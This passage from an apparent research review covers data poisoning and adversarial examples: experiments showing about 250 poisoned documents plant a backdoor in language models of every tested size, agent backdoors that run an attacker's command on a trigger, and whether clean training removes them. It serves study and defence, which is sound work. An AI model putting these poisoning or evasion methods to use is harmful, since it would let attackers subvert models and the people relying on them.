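A backdoor is different because its trigger hardly ever occurs in honest text, so the training data contains almost no honest examples that contradict the poison. Training on honest text can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because it changes the same parameters. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which might offset some of the poison's dilution by honest text. These arguments are not enough to determine how much poison a real model needs.

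### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. They trained four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of training text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they ran each version with three random seeds.

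The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is low for coherent text and very high for random text. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

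The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. In the 250-document runs, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

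The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not become clearly less effective. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training at every model size, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Models therefore seemed to learn it after a certain number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

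### Separating the count from the percentage

In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more data. A larger model might learn the backdoor more easily and a larger data set might dilute it, so the two effects could cancel. The runs with half and double the usual text help to rule this out, because the amount of clean text varied fourfold while model size stayed the same, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them.

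Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of public models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point, this time using poisoned examples to teach it a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Copies that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text each learned the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples.

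How the poisoned examples were grouped into batches mattered, as well as their number. When the researchers packed many into the same batch, the model needed more in total to learn the behaviour. A model updates its parameters once per batch, so it may need a certain number of separate updates that include poisoned examples. The effect would matter little to an attacker whose documents are scattered across the web.

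The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

The percentage of poisoned data still matters for other kinds of damage. Halder and colleagues found that quality on clean text declines as a power of the poison rate. Unpoisoned examples compete with poisoned ones on clean text, so it is not surprising that dilution reduces the damage there.

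The main experiment tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is less harmful than what a real attacker might want and probably easy to learn, since any random text will do. The researchers also tested these models straight after pretraining, before the later stages that turn a language model into a product. When they kept training some of the Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data.

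### A harder behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous backdoor in agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's machine. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then trained each model further in three stages, using only clean data: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

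The researchers tested the finished agents on about 1,000 requests, trying each one 32 times. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one try produced the command, because a deployed agent may encounter the same trigger many times.

| Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Range over three training runs | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
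| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

The attack's success rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. On a single try, the attack on the largest model worked about half the time, not nine times in ten. Successes also clustered on certain requests and in certain training runs. On the middle-sized model, 10.9% of single tries succeeded, and at least one of 32 tries succeeded on 51.9% of requests. If every try had had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 97%.

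These results are for a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request. With a second kind of trigger, a rare string that the attacker has to put in front of the agent, the largest model's success rate over 32 tries averaged only 10.5%. Hu and colleagues used this weaker trigger to test smaller amounts of poison, with a single training run at each level:

- At 0.1% poison, the success rate was 20.0%.
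- At 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, it was 0.8%.
- At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%.

The fall from 92.7% to 1.4% therefore reflects both less poison and a weaker trigger, so the fair comparison is between 20.0% and 1.4%. The small rise at the end, from 8 to 14 requests out of 1,000, is probably noise. Still, the attack succeeded in 1.4% of requests with the trigger, while the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without it. In separate runs with 250 documents, the attack never succeeded with either trigger at any size tested.

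### Why 250 is not a universal number

Hu and colleagues needed far more than 250 documents, which is consistent with the earlier result because their agent experiment tested a different behaviour. Souly and colleagues kept the behaviour fixed and varied only the amount of clean text. Their attack succeeds if the model produces any random text, whereas the attack on agents succeeds only if the model produces one exact command, in a format that the poisoned documents never contained, after three more stages of training.

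Counts of poisoned documents are also hard to compare across experiments because the documents differ in length. They averaged 1,680 tokens in the gibberish experiment but only about 200 in the agent experiment, so 2,500 of the short documents contain about as many tokens as 300 of the long ones.

The style of the poisoned documents also matters. Hu and colleagues compared two styles of document that linked the trigger to the command. At the same 0.1% of the text, one style gave the 92.7% in the table and the other gave 3.2%. A defender could therefore predict very little about the result from the amount of poison alone.

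There is also some evidence that the number of poisoned documents doesn't determine the outcome, even for one behaviour and one style. With the rare trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The older view would predict the lower rate in the second model, because the poison was more diluted in its training data. But each figure comes from a single run, and runs with identical settings differed widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

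### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Developers usually control the later stages of training more tightly than the web text used for pretraining. Experiments so far have given conflicting results on whether clean data in those stages reliably removes backdoors. If it did, poisoned web pages would matter much less.

In June 2026, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues reported in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that clean preference training reduced a backdoor's success rate to almost zero. They had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so that a trigger phrase made the models comply with harmful requests. In October, Hu and colleagues reported that preference training left their backdoor almost unchanged. In their largest model, the success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% before preference training and 91.3% after. The single-try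 rate also barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.3%, so the more generous 32-try measure doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ.

| | Sanderson and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stage with poison | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| Amount of poison | About 22 or 90 examples | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens |
| Planted behaviour | Complying with harmful requests | Running one particular command |
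| Clean preference data | Conversations about harmful requests | Conversations about harmful requests |
| Success rate afterwards | Near zero | Almost unchanged |

Both groups took their preference data from the same public collection, which is designed to train models to handle harmful requests safely. This data trained Sanderson and colleagues' models directly against the planted behaviour. It had little to do with the behaviour that Hu and colleagues planted, because the requests that set off the command were ordinary computing tasks. This difference may well be the main reason the results differed.

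Other experiments fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues poisoned a Pythia model with a backdoor that made it switch to German. They then trained it to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the backdoor, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This result is evidence against the claim that backdoors survive later training, although Hu and colleagues cite the study in support of that claim. Souly and colleagues also describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived safety training while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but does not teach it to resist a trigger for gibberish.

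However, none of these studies varied only the relevance of the clean data. The agent experiment also used far more poisoned data and introduced it earlier, and either difference could have made its backdoor more durable. If durability does depend on relevance, developers can remove backdoors that ordinary safety training happens to oppose, but not those that nobody anticipated.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that even their backdoor was only "deactivated" rather than erased. Their best evidence comes from a form of preference training that uses a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Poisoning only the reward model's data or only the fine-tuning data had almost no effect, but poisoning both produced a strong attack on all but the smallest model. However, that experiment had no clean training stage between the two poisoned ones, so the second may only have maintained the backdoor.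 When the researchers added a clean stage of preference training, the poisoned reward model could not restore the backdoor. That result seems more consistent with real removal, at least as far as this attack can show.

In an older experiment, a backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network that classified US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, a yellow square. A network trained without poisoned data lost only about 2.5 points when the trigger was present. Retraining left the earlier layers unchanged, and some of their neurons still responded to the trigger. The attacker could strengthen the remaining effect by amplifying these neurons before handing over the network, but this also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs.

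### Larger models

In the agent experiment, every model read the same amount of text, so the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% probably reflects model size. The exact slope is uncertain because each size had only three runs and the results varied widely. But according to Souly and colleagues, a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues' poisoned reward model likewise failed against their smallest model but worked on the larger ones.

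The gibberish experiment showed no such trend, but in that experiment the amount of clean text grew along with the model. To reconcile the two findings, Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn a backdoor more easily while extra clean text weakens it a little, so the number of poisoned documents needed could stay about constant when both grow together.

The models trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. The leading commercial models are far larger, and their training is more elaborate. Nothing in these experiments suggests that size will protect them, but a precise forecast for such models would require extrapolating far beyond what was tested.

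### Poison that has to compete with honest data

An attacker may want to make all of a regression model's predictions worse rather than plant a hidden trigger. Regression models predict a number, such as the time until an aircraft engine needs maintenance. The poisoned records have to outweigh clean records about the same engines, so the percentage of poisoned records is again the natural measure.

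*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who want to do damage without being noticed. Such attackers face a trade-off between how many values they change and how far they change each one. For example, an attacker can raise an average by 0.1 standard deviations by making 1% of the values 10 standard deviations too high, or by making 10% of them one standard deviation too high. The extreme values would be obvious, but the mild ones would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. An attacker could plausibly control 10% of the data if the data come from sensors, because many sensors share the same design, and an attacker who can break into one can often break into the rest.

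These mild attacks got past the existing defences, even though the attacker had not tailored them to any one defence. Some defences made the model worse than no defence would have. Many work by discarding the records that fit the model worst, so they may remove unusual but genuine records and keep poison that looks typical. Most also depend on knowing what share of the data is poisoned, which defenders rarely do. The noisier the genuine data, the easier it is to hide poison in it, much as Diakonikolas and Kane's theory would suggest.

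### How far the number can be forecast

The most precise forecasts come from fine-tuning, where experiments are cheap enough to repeat many times. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with the backdoor that makes a model switch to German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size. Under that formula, 100 times as much clean data raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%. They caution that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is safer to use within the tested range than beyond it.

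The learning rate, a training setting that controls how far each example moves the model's parameters, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An outside attacker usually doesn't know the learning rate, but a developer does and could run small tests to estimate how many poisoned examples a given backdoor would need under the planned training.

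The forecast for pretraining is coarser. Installing the gibberish backdoor takes somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and training sets of 6 to 260 billion tokens, so a larger training set is not a defence in itself. This range doesn't predict how many web pages an attacker would have to alter, because most planted text never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates the chance that it does at about 0.13% per attempt. For the agent backdoor, results vary too much between runs and styles of poison to support even a coarse forecast.

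An attacker who has planted a working backdoor can predict which inputs will fail, because they contain the trigger. The traffic-sign network misread about nine in ten stop signs that carried its trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make this prediction, and standard tests don't help. In the agent experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on such tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

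## Experiments on inputs built to cause errors

An evasion attack changes only the input to a trained model, so unlike planting a backdoor, it requires no influence over training. Experiments since 2013 have shown that image classifiers trained in the ordinary way nearly always fail under such attacks. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and their explanations lead to different predictions about which models will fail and which attacks will work on more than one model.

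### The discovery

Biggio and colleagues attacked trained classifiers, including detectors of malicious PDF files, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). They altered inputs by following the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Later that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that image-recognition networks misclassify images after changes that people can hardly see. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

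For each image x, they looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimise the length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel staying within its normal range

It is hard to find the exact smallest change to an image that makes a network give a chosen wrong label. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" therefore minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. This worked on every image tried, for every network in the study. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich".

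These changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. On handwritten digits, changes that typically shifted each pixel by 6% of the brightness range lowered a network's accuracy to 0%. With random noise about sixteen times as strong, people could hardly read the digits, but the network's accuracy was still 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. This would explain why ordinary test sets don't contain them, but not why training produces them. The linear argument and the theorems on concentration of measure were later attempts to explain that.

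### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the cause lies in the data. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

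It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the threat model allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but loses its correlation with the label under attack. The average of the 10,000 weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task is an example. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it does not favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

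To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in four steps:

1. Take an ordinary image, say of a dog, and pick a target class, say "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly, until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

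In one version, they picked the target class at random. In the other, they gave each class a fixed target, such as "cat" for all dogs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

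The fixed targets are the more convincing test. If a network learned from this training set what dogs look like to people, it would call every ordinary dog a cat, and its accuracy would be close to zero. Guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would give 10%. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the small alterations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary cat pictures and help to identify them. The random targets are slightly weaker evidence, because Goh showed that a small part of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the alterations.

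The new network's accuracy on real photographs shows that it learned useful features, even if those features were quirks copied from the network used for the attack. The experiment doesn't show that all adversarial examples arise from such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful.

They also tried the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network given only ordinary training on these images was fairly robust to attack. This is good evidence that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

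### When an attack transfers

If non-robust features are part of the data, two networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones. A change that reverses such a feature should then fool both networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a critical reply, acknowledges that this view explains such transfer well.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction by training five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. Attacks built against the ResNet-50 worked most often on the designs that learned most from these images. The result fits the theory, but five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

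Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer between small digit classifiers. They split 60,000 digits in half and trained networks on each half. They attacked one network and showed the altered digits to the others, first with the original change (about 0.06 of the brightness range) and then with the change enlarged to 0.1.

| Second network | Errors at original size | Errors when enlarged | Errors under random noise of size 0.1 |
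|---|---|---|---|
| Different design, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same design, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

Transfer therefore depends heavily on the size of the change. The second network in the bottom row misread 2.1% of unaltered digits, so 5.9% is only a small increase. A small effect makes sense because the search looked for the smallest change that would fool the first network, and another network's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place. An attacker who can't see the target model can compensate by making a larger change. Transfer also isn't symmetrical. At the original size, attacks in the opposite direction between the two networks trained on the same half produced an error rate of only 6.25%.

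An attack can also fail to transfer because two models have learned different things from the same kind of data. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that differed only in their random starting values. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs varied independently, 33% when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring. The correlations limited how the networks could arrange their internal features, so separately trained networks ended up nearly alike.

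This suggests that a defender could estimate the risk of transfer by comparing the internal geometry of two models. But these were toy networks with known features, and the rates varied widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the paired case.

### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set for "cat", they start from random static and repeatedly change it to raise the network's confidence in "cat" until that confidence passes 90%. They then estimate in two ways how many dimensions the samples span.

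The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the main directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2. If the samples vary equally in all D directions, the ratio is D.

The other estimate uses each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d). This is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500, so in many dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away. With any practical number of samples this method underestimates high dimensions, so it gives only a lower bound.

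| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | About 10 | About 20 |
| Images an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 or so |

By the first measure, an ordinary network's "cat" images extend in 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. The paper's headline comparison, 3,060 against 20, mixes the two measures. The comparison is 3,060 against 10 by the first measure and at least 500 against 20 by the second.

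A toy model shows why this could make a network fragile. Suppose the "cat" region is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and both its centre and the image under attack are random points in a cube with sides of length 1. In each direction, the difference between the two points has a variance of 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing can reduce that difference. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is therefore about

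(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. The second term depends on the size of the ellipsoid. For the sizes that Salvatore and colleagues chose, they report a fall in the total from about 500 to about 50.

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but changing every number by 8/255 moves an image a distance of only 1.7. The toy model therefore gets the direction of the effect right, but it doesn't put a typical image within reach of the usual attack.

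The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had been trained to lower this dimension. Networks with a higher dimension had lower robust accuracy, and random static was closer to the "cat" region in networks where that region had more dimensions. In the most robust networks, a few classes had participation ratios of roughly 80 to 140, and some of their samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Samples from the other networks mostly looked like static.

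The sampling method may explain part of this pattern. Static varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change makes a network confident, the samples are still mostly static, and their participation ratio stays near 3,072. The ratio can fall only if the network requires a large change. High dimension may therefore be another symptom of fragility rather than its cause. Results for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, raise the same doubt, because the samples for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom". Researchers could test this by training a network to have low-dimensional classes, without showing it any attacked images, and checking whether it resists attack.

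### Features that share dimensions

The third explanation is about how networks store information. A layer with n neurons can represent n features without overlap by giving each its own direction at right angles to the rest. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

Suppose two neurons represent five features as arrows 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring arrows overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31. If an input contains both neighbours of an absent feature at full strength, the absent feature still gets a reading of 0.62. Ordinary inputs seldom contain both neighbours, so the network can filter out weak readings. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once, until the false reading is too strong to filter out.

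Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give four lines of evidence that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples:

1. It could explain the main facts, including why the changes look like noise and why attacks transfer. It could also explain why networks learn from the "wrong" labels of Ilyas and colleagues: the alterations would contain overlapping traces of features that really are useful.
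2. In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons, Gorton and Lewis increased superposition by making each feature rarer. The networks became more vulnerable.
3. Adversarial training of the same toy networks reduced superposition.
4. In ResNet-18, adversarially trained versions also seemed to have less superposition. The measure was indirect: a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds a layer's activity from a few features at a time, made smaller errors on these versions.

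The second test is the most direct test of the cause, but it covers only toy networks. Making features rarer also changes the data, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, have hidden the effect. They acknowledge that nobody can yet control superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues made the prediction more precise. In their toy task, an input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute it after every attack. The network had to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps between classes, and attacks found by following the gradient closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be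 a perfect match). When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. This result is less informative than it seems, because the network could then learn the exact rule, and a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, whatever causes them in other networks. In a better test, they kept the layer's size fixed and added classes, which steadily reduced accuracy under attack.

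The same calculation worked less well on photographs. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the structure of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes in the last layer is therefore probably not the main reason ordinary image classifiers fail. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but it is harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

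Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on how common superposition is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic reports that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. By contrast, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in their image networks seemed no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons.

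If the newer findings also hold for image classifiers, they weaken the premise somewhat. Representing one concept with positive activity and another with negative activity is close to an arrangement that made Gorton and Lewis's toy networks unusually hard to attack. But superposition works best when overlapping features aren't active together on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can still activate them together. Some overlap is also unavoidable, as when ResNet-18 calculates scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

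### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most existing results fit more than one explanation. For example, adversarial training makes networks rely less on non-robust features, lowers the dimension of their classes and seems to reduce superposition, so comparing robust networks with ordinary ones can't show which of these changes makes them robust.

| Explanation | What should make a network more robust | When attacks should transfer |
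|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Removing fragile patterns from the training data | When networks learn the same fragile patterns |
| Dimension of classes | Shrinking the region that a network confidently assigns to each class | No definite prediction |
| Superposition | Giving the network room to store features separately | When networks arrange their features alike |

A more decisive experiment would vary the data and the network independently. Researchers could generate two sets of artificial images with known predictive patterns, one with fragile patterns (non-robust features) and one without. On each set, they could train a narrow network, which has to store features in superposition, and a wide one, which doesn't. If superposition is the main cause, the narrow network should fail even without fragile patterns. If fragile patterns are the main cause, the wide network should fail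 whenever they are present. Measuring the dimension of the classes in all four cases would show whether dimension predicts anything that the other two factors don't.

Toy experiments suggest that either cause, overlapping features or fragile patterns in the data, can be enough to produce failures. The narrow networks of Stevinson and colleagues failed even though their data contained no fragile patterns separate from the correct rule. Tsipras and colleagues' linear classifiers failed because of weak features, although they had no hidden layer in which features could overlap. It is still unknown how much each cause contributes in networks trained on real photographs.

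### How failure rates grow with effort

A failure rate means little without the number of tries behind it. If each try succeeds with chance p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within 100 tries and a 99.3% chance within 500. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, so each try needs a new alteration. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating the same prompt counts as a new try.

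The probability of an error, p, depends on what the attacker knows. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, random noise with a typical size of 0.1 caused no errors in one digit classifier, while a change of 0.058 designed with full knowledge of the classifier caused an error every time.

The formula also assumes that every target is equally easy. Suppose instead that p varies from target to target and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of targets that withstand n tries is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is exactly

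1 / (n + 1)

After 100 tries, about 1% of the targets are still unbroken. If every target had the same chance p = ½ of breaking on each try, which gives the same average, almost none would remain. The difference comes from the hardest targets. Those with p well below 1/n will probably survive n tries, and they make up roughly 1/n of all targets. More generally, if the share of targets with a chance below p is proportional to p^b for small p, the share that survives n tries falls as n^(−b), a power law. With b = ½, an attacker needs 100 times as many tries to reduce the number of survivors tenfold.

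Extrapolating from an average success rate is risky when an attack is more likely to succeed on some requests than on others. The attack on Hu and colleagues' agents, for example, succeeded on far fewer requests within 32 tries than its average single-try rate would imply. If the share of requests that have resisted every try follows a power law, a tester can predict it better by measuring it at, say, 10, 30 and 100 tries and extending the line on logarithmic axes, as long as the hardest requests follow the same pattern as the rest.

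Developers face a related problem when a model passes a test of a few thousand prompts and then receives millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, even when that chance is too small to show up in testing. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. In a simplified case, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, one might expect the riskiest of 10,000 to have about a one-in-10,000 chance. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

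This is an aggregate prediction, since it gives the size of the worst risk but doesn't identify the prompt that would produce it. It also relies on the i.i.d. assumption that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who searches for bad prompts would find them sooner than predicted.

### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, the best model correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. The attacks therefore cause new errors on about 20% of the test images. An undefended network in the same ranking scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Predicting which images will fail under attack is easy for that network,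 because all of them do.

These figures are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. The second-place model's score of 75.28% under the standard attacks would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its defence cut the score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

Progress has slowed. In the ranking, an influential method of adversarial training published in 2018 scores 44.04%, and the best model from 2020 scores about 66%. The current record was set in 2024 by a model trained with 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in the ranking and found none newer than 2024. This may be partly because researchers have stopped submitting models.

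Defended models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 41 of the CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of exactly the same design and found that the defended models were on average 7.9 points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 14 points for the ten models with an exact match. Published papers rarely report this loss because they usually compare a defended model only with other defended models.

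### Do larger models resist better?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They counted how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image that it had previously classified correctly, and fitted the line

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

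Each tenfold increase in size therefore goes with a drop of about 13 percentage points. The line gives 42% for a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters and 20% for the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.14 billion. That model's measured rate was 10.3%, so individual models can fall far from the line. The line also reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend can't continue past that size.

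Larger models had usually been trained on more images too. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in model size was still associated with a drop of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a drop of only 0.5. But the largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many, so the quality of the data may matter more than the amount.

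The attacks included random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of familiar objects. None used a model's gradients or answers to tailor the change to that model. They are therefore closer to the distribution shifts on which accurate models usually do better anyway, and the study doesn't show that a larger model would resist an attacker who searches for its weaknesses. Zimmerli and colleagues call for tests with gradient-based attacks.

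Model size has a less consistent effect on robustness to tailored attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier ImageNet work in which larger models generally had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but those models were adversarially trained. They also cite a language-model study in which larger models were not consistently more robust. The research behind the current CIFAR-10 record predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the models and data sets became, partly because some altered images also fool people.

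## Defences tested by attackers who adapt

A defence needs to be tested against attacks designed to get around it, because a real opponent may study the defence before attacking. An opponent who does this is called an adaptive attacker. Ordinary test sets don't include such attacks, since their cases are chosen without the model in mind. Since 2018, researchers acting as adaptive attackers have broken most of the defences they examined, including many that had done well in their inventors' own tests.

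### A test set written by the opponent

Suppose a company tests its defence on 1,000 known attacks and it stops 990. If future attacks came from the same source as these, Hoeffding's bound would put the failure rate at no more than about 5%. That forecast is useful for people who reuse old attacks. But an attacker who knows how the defence works can try variations in private and send only one that gets through. That attack isn't a random draw from the same source as the test attacks, so the 99% score doesn't estimate the defence's chance of stopping it.

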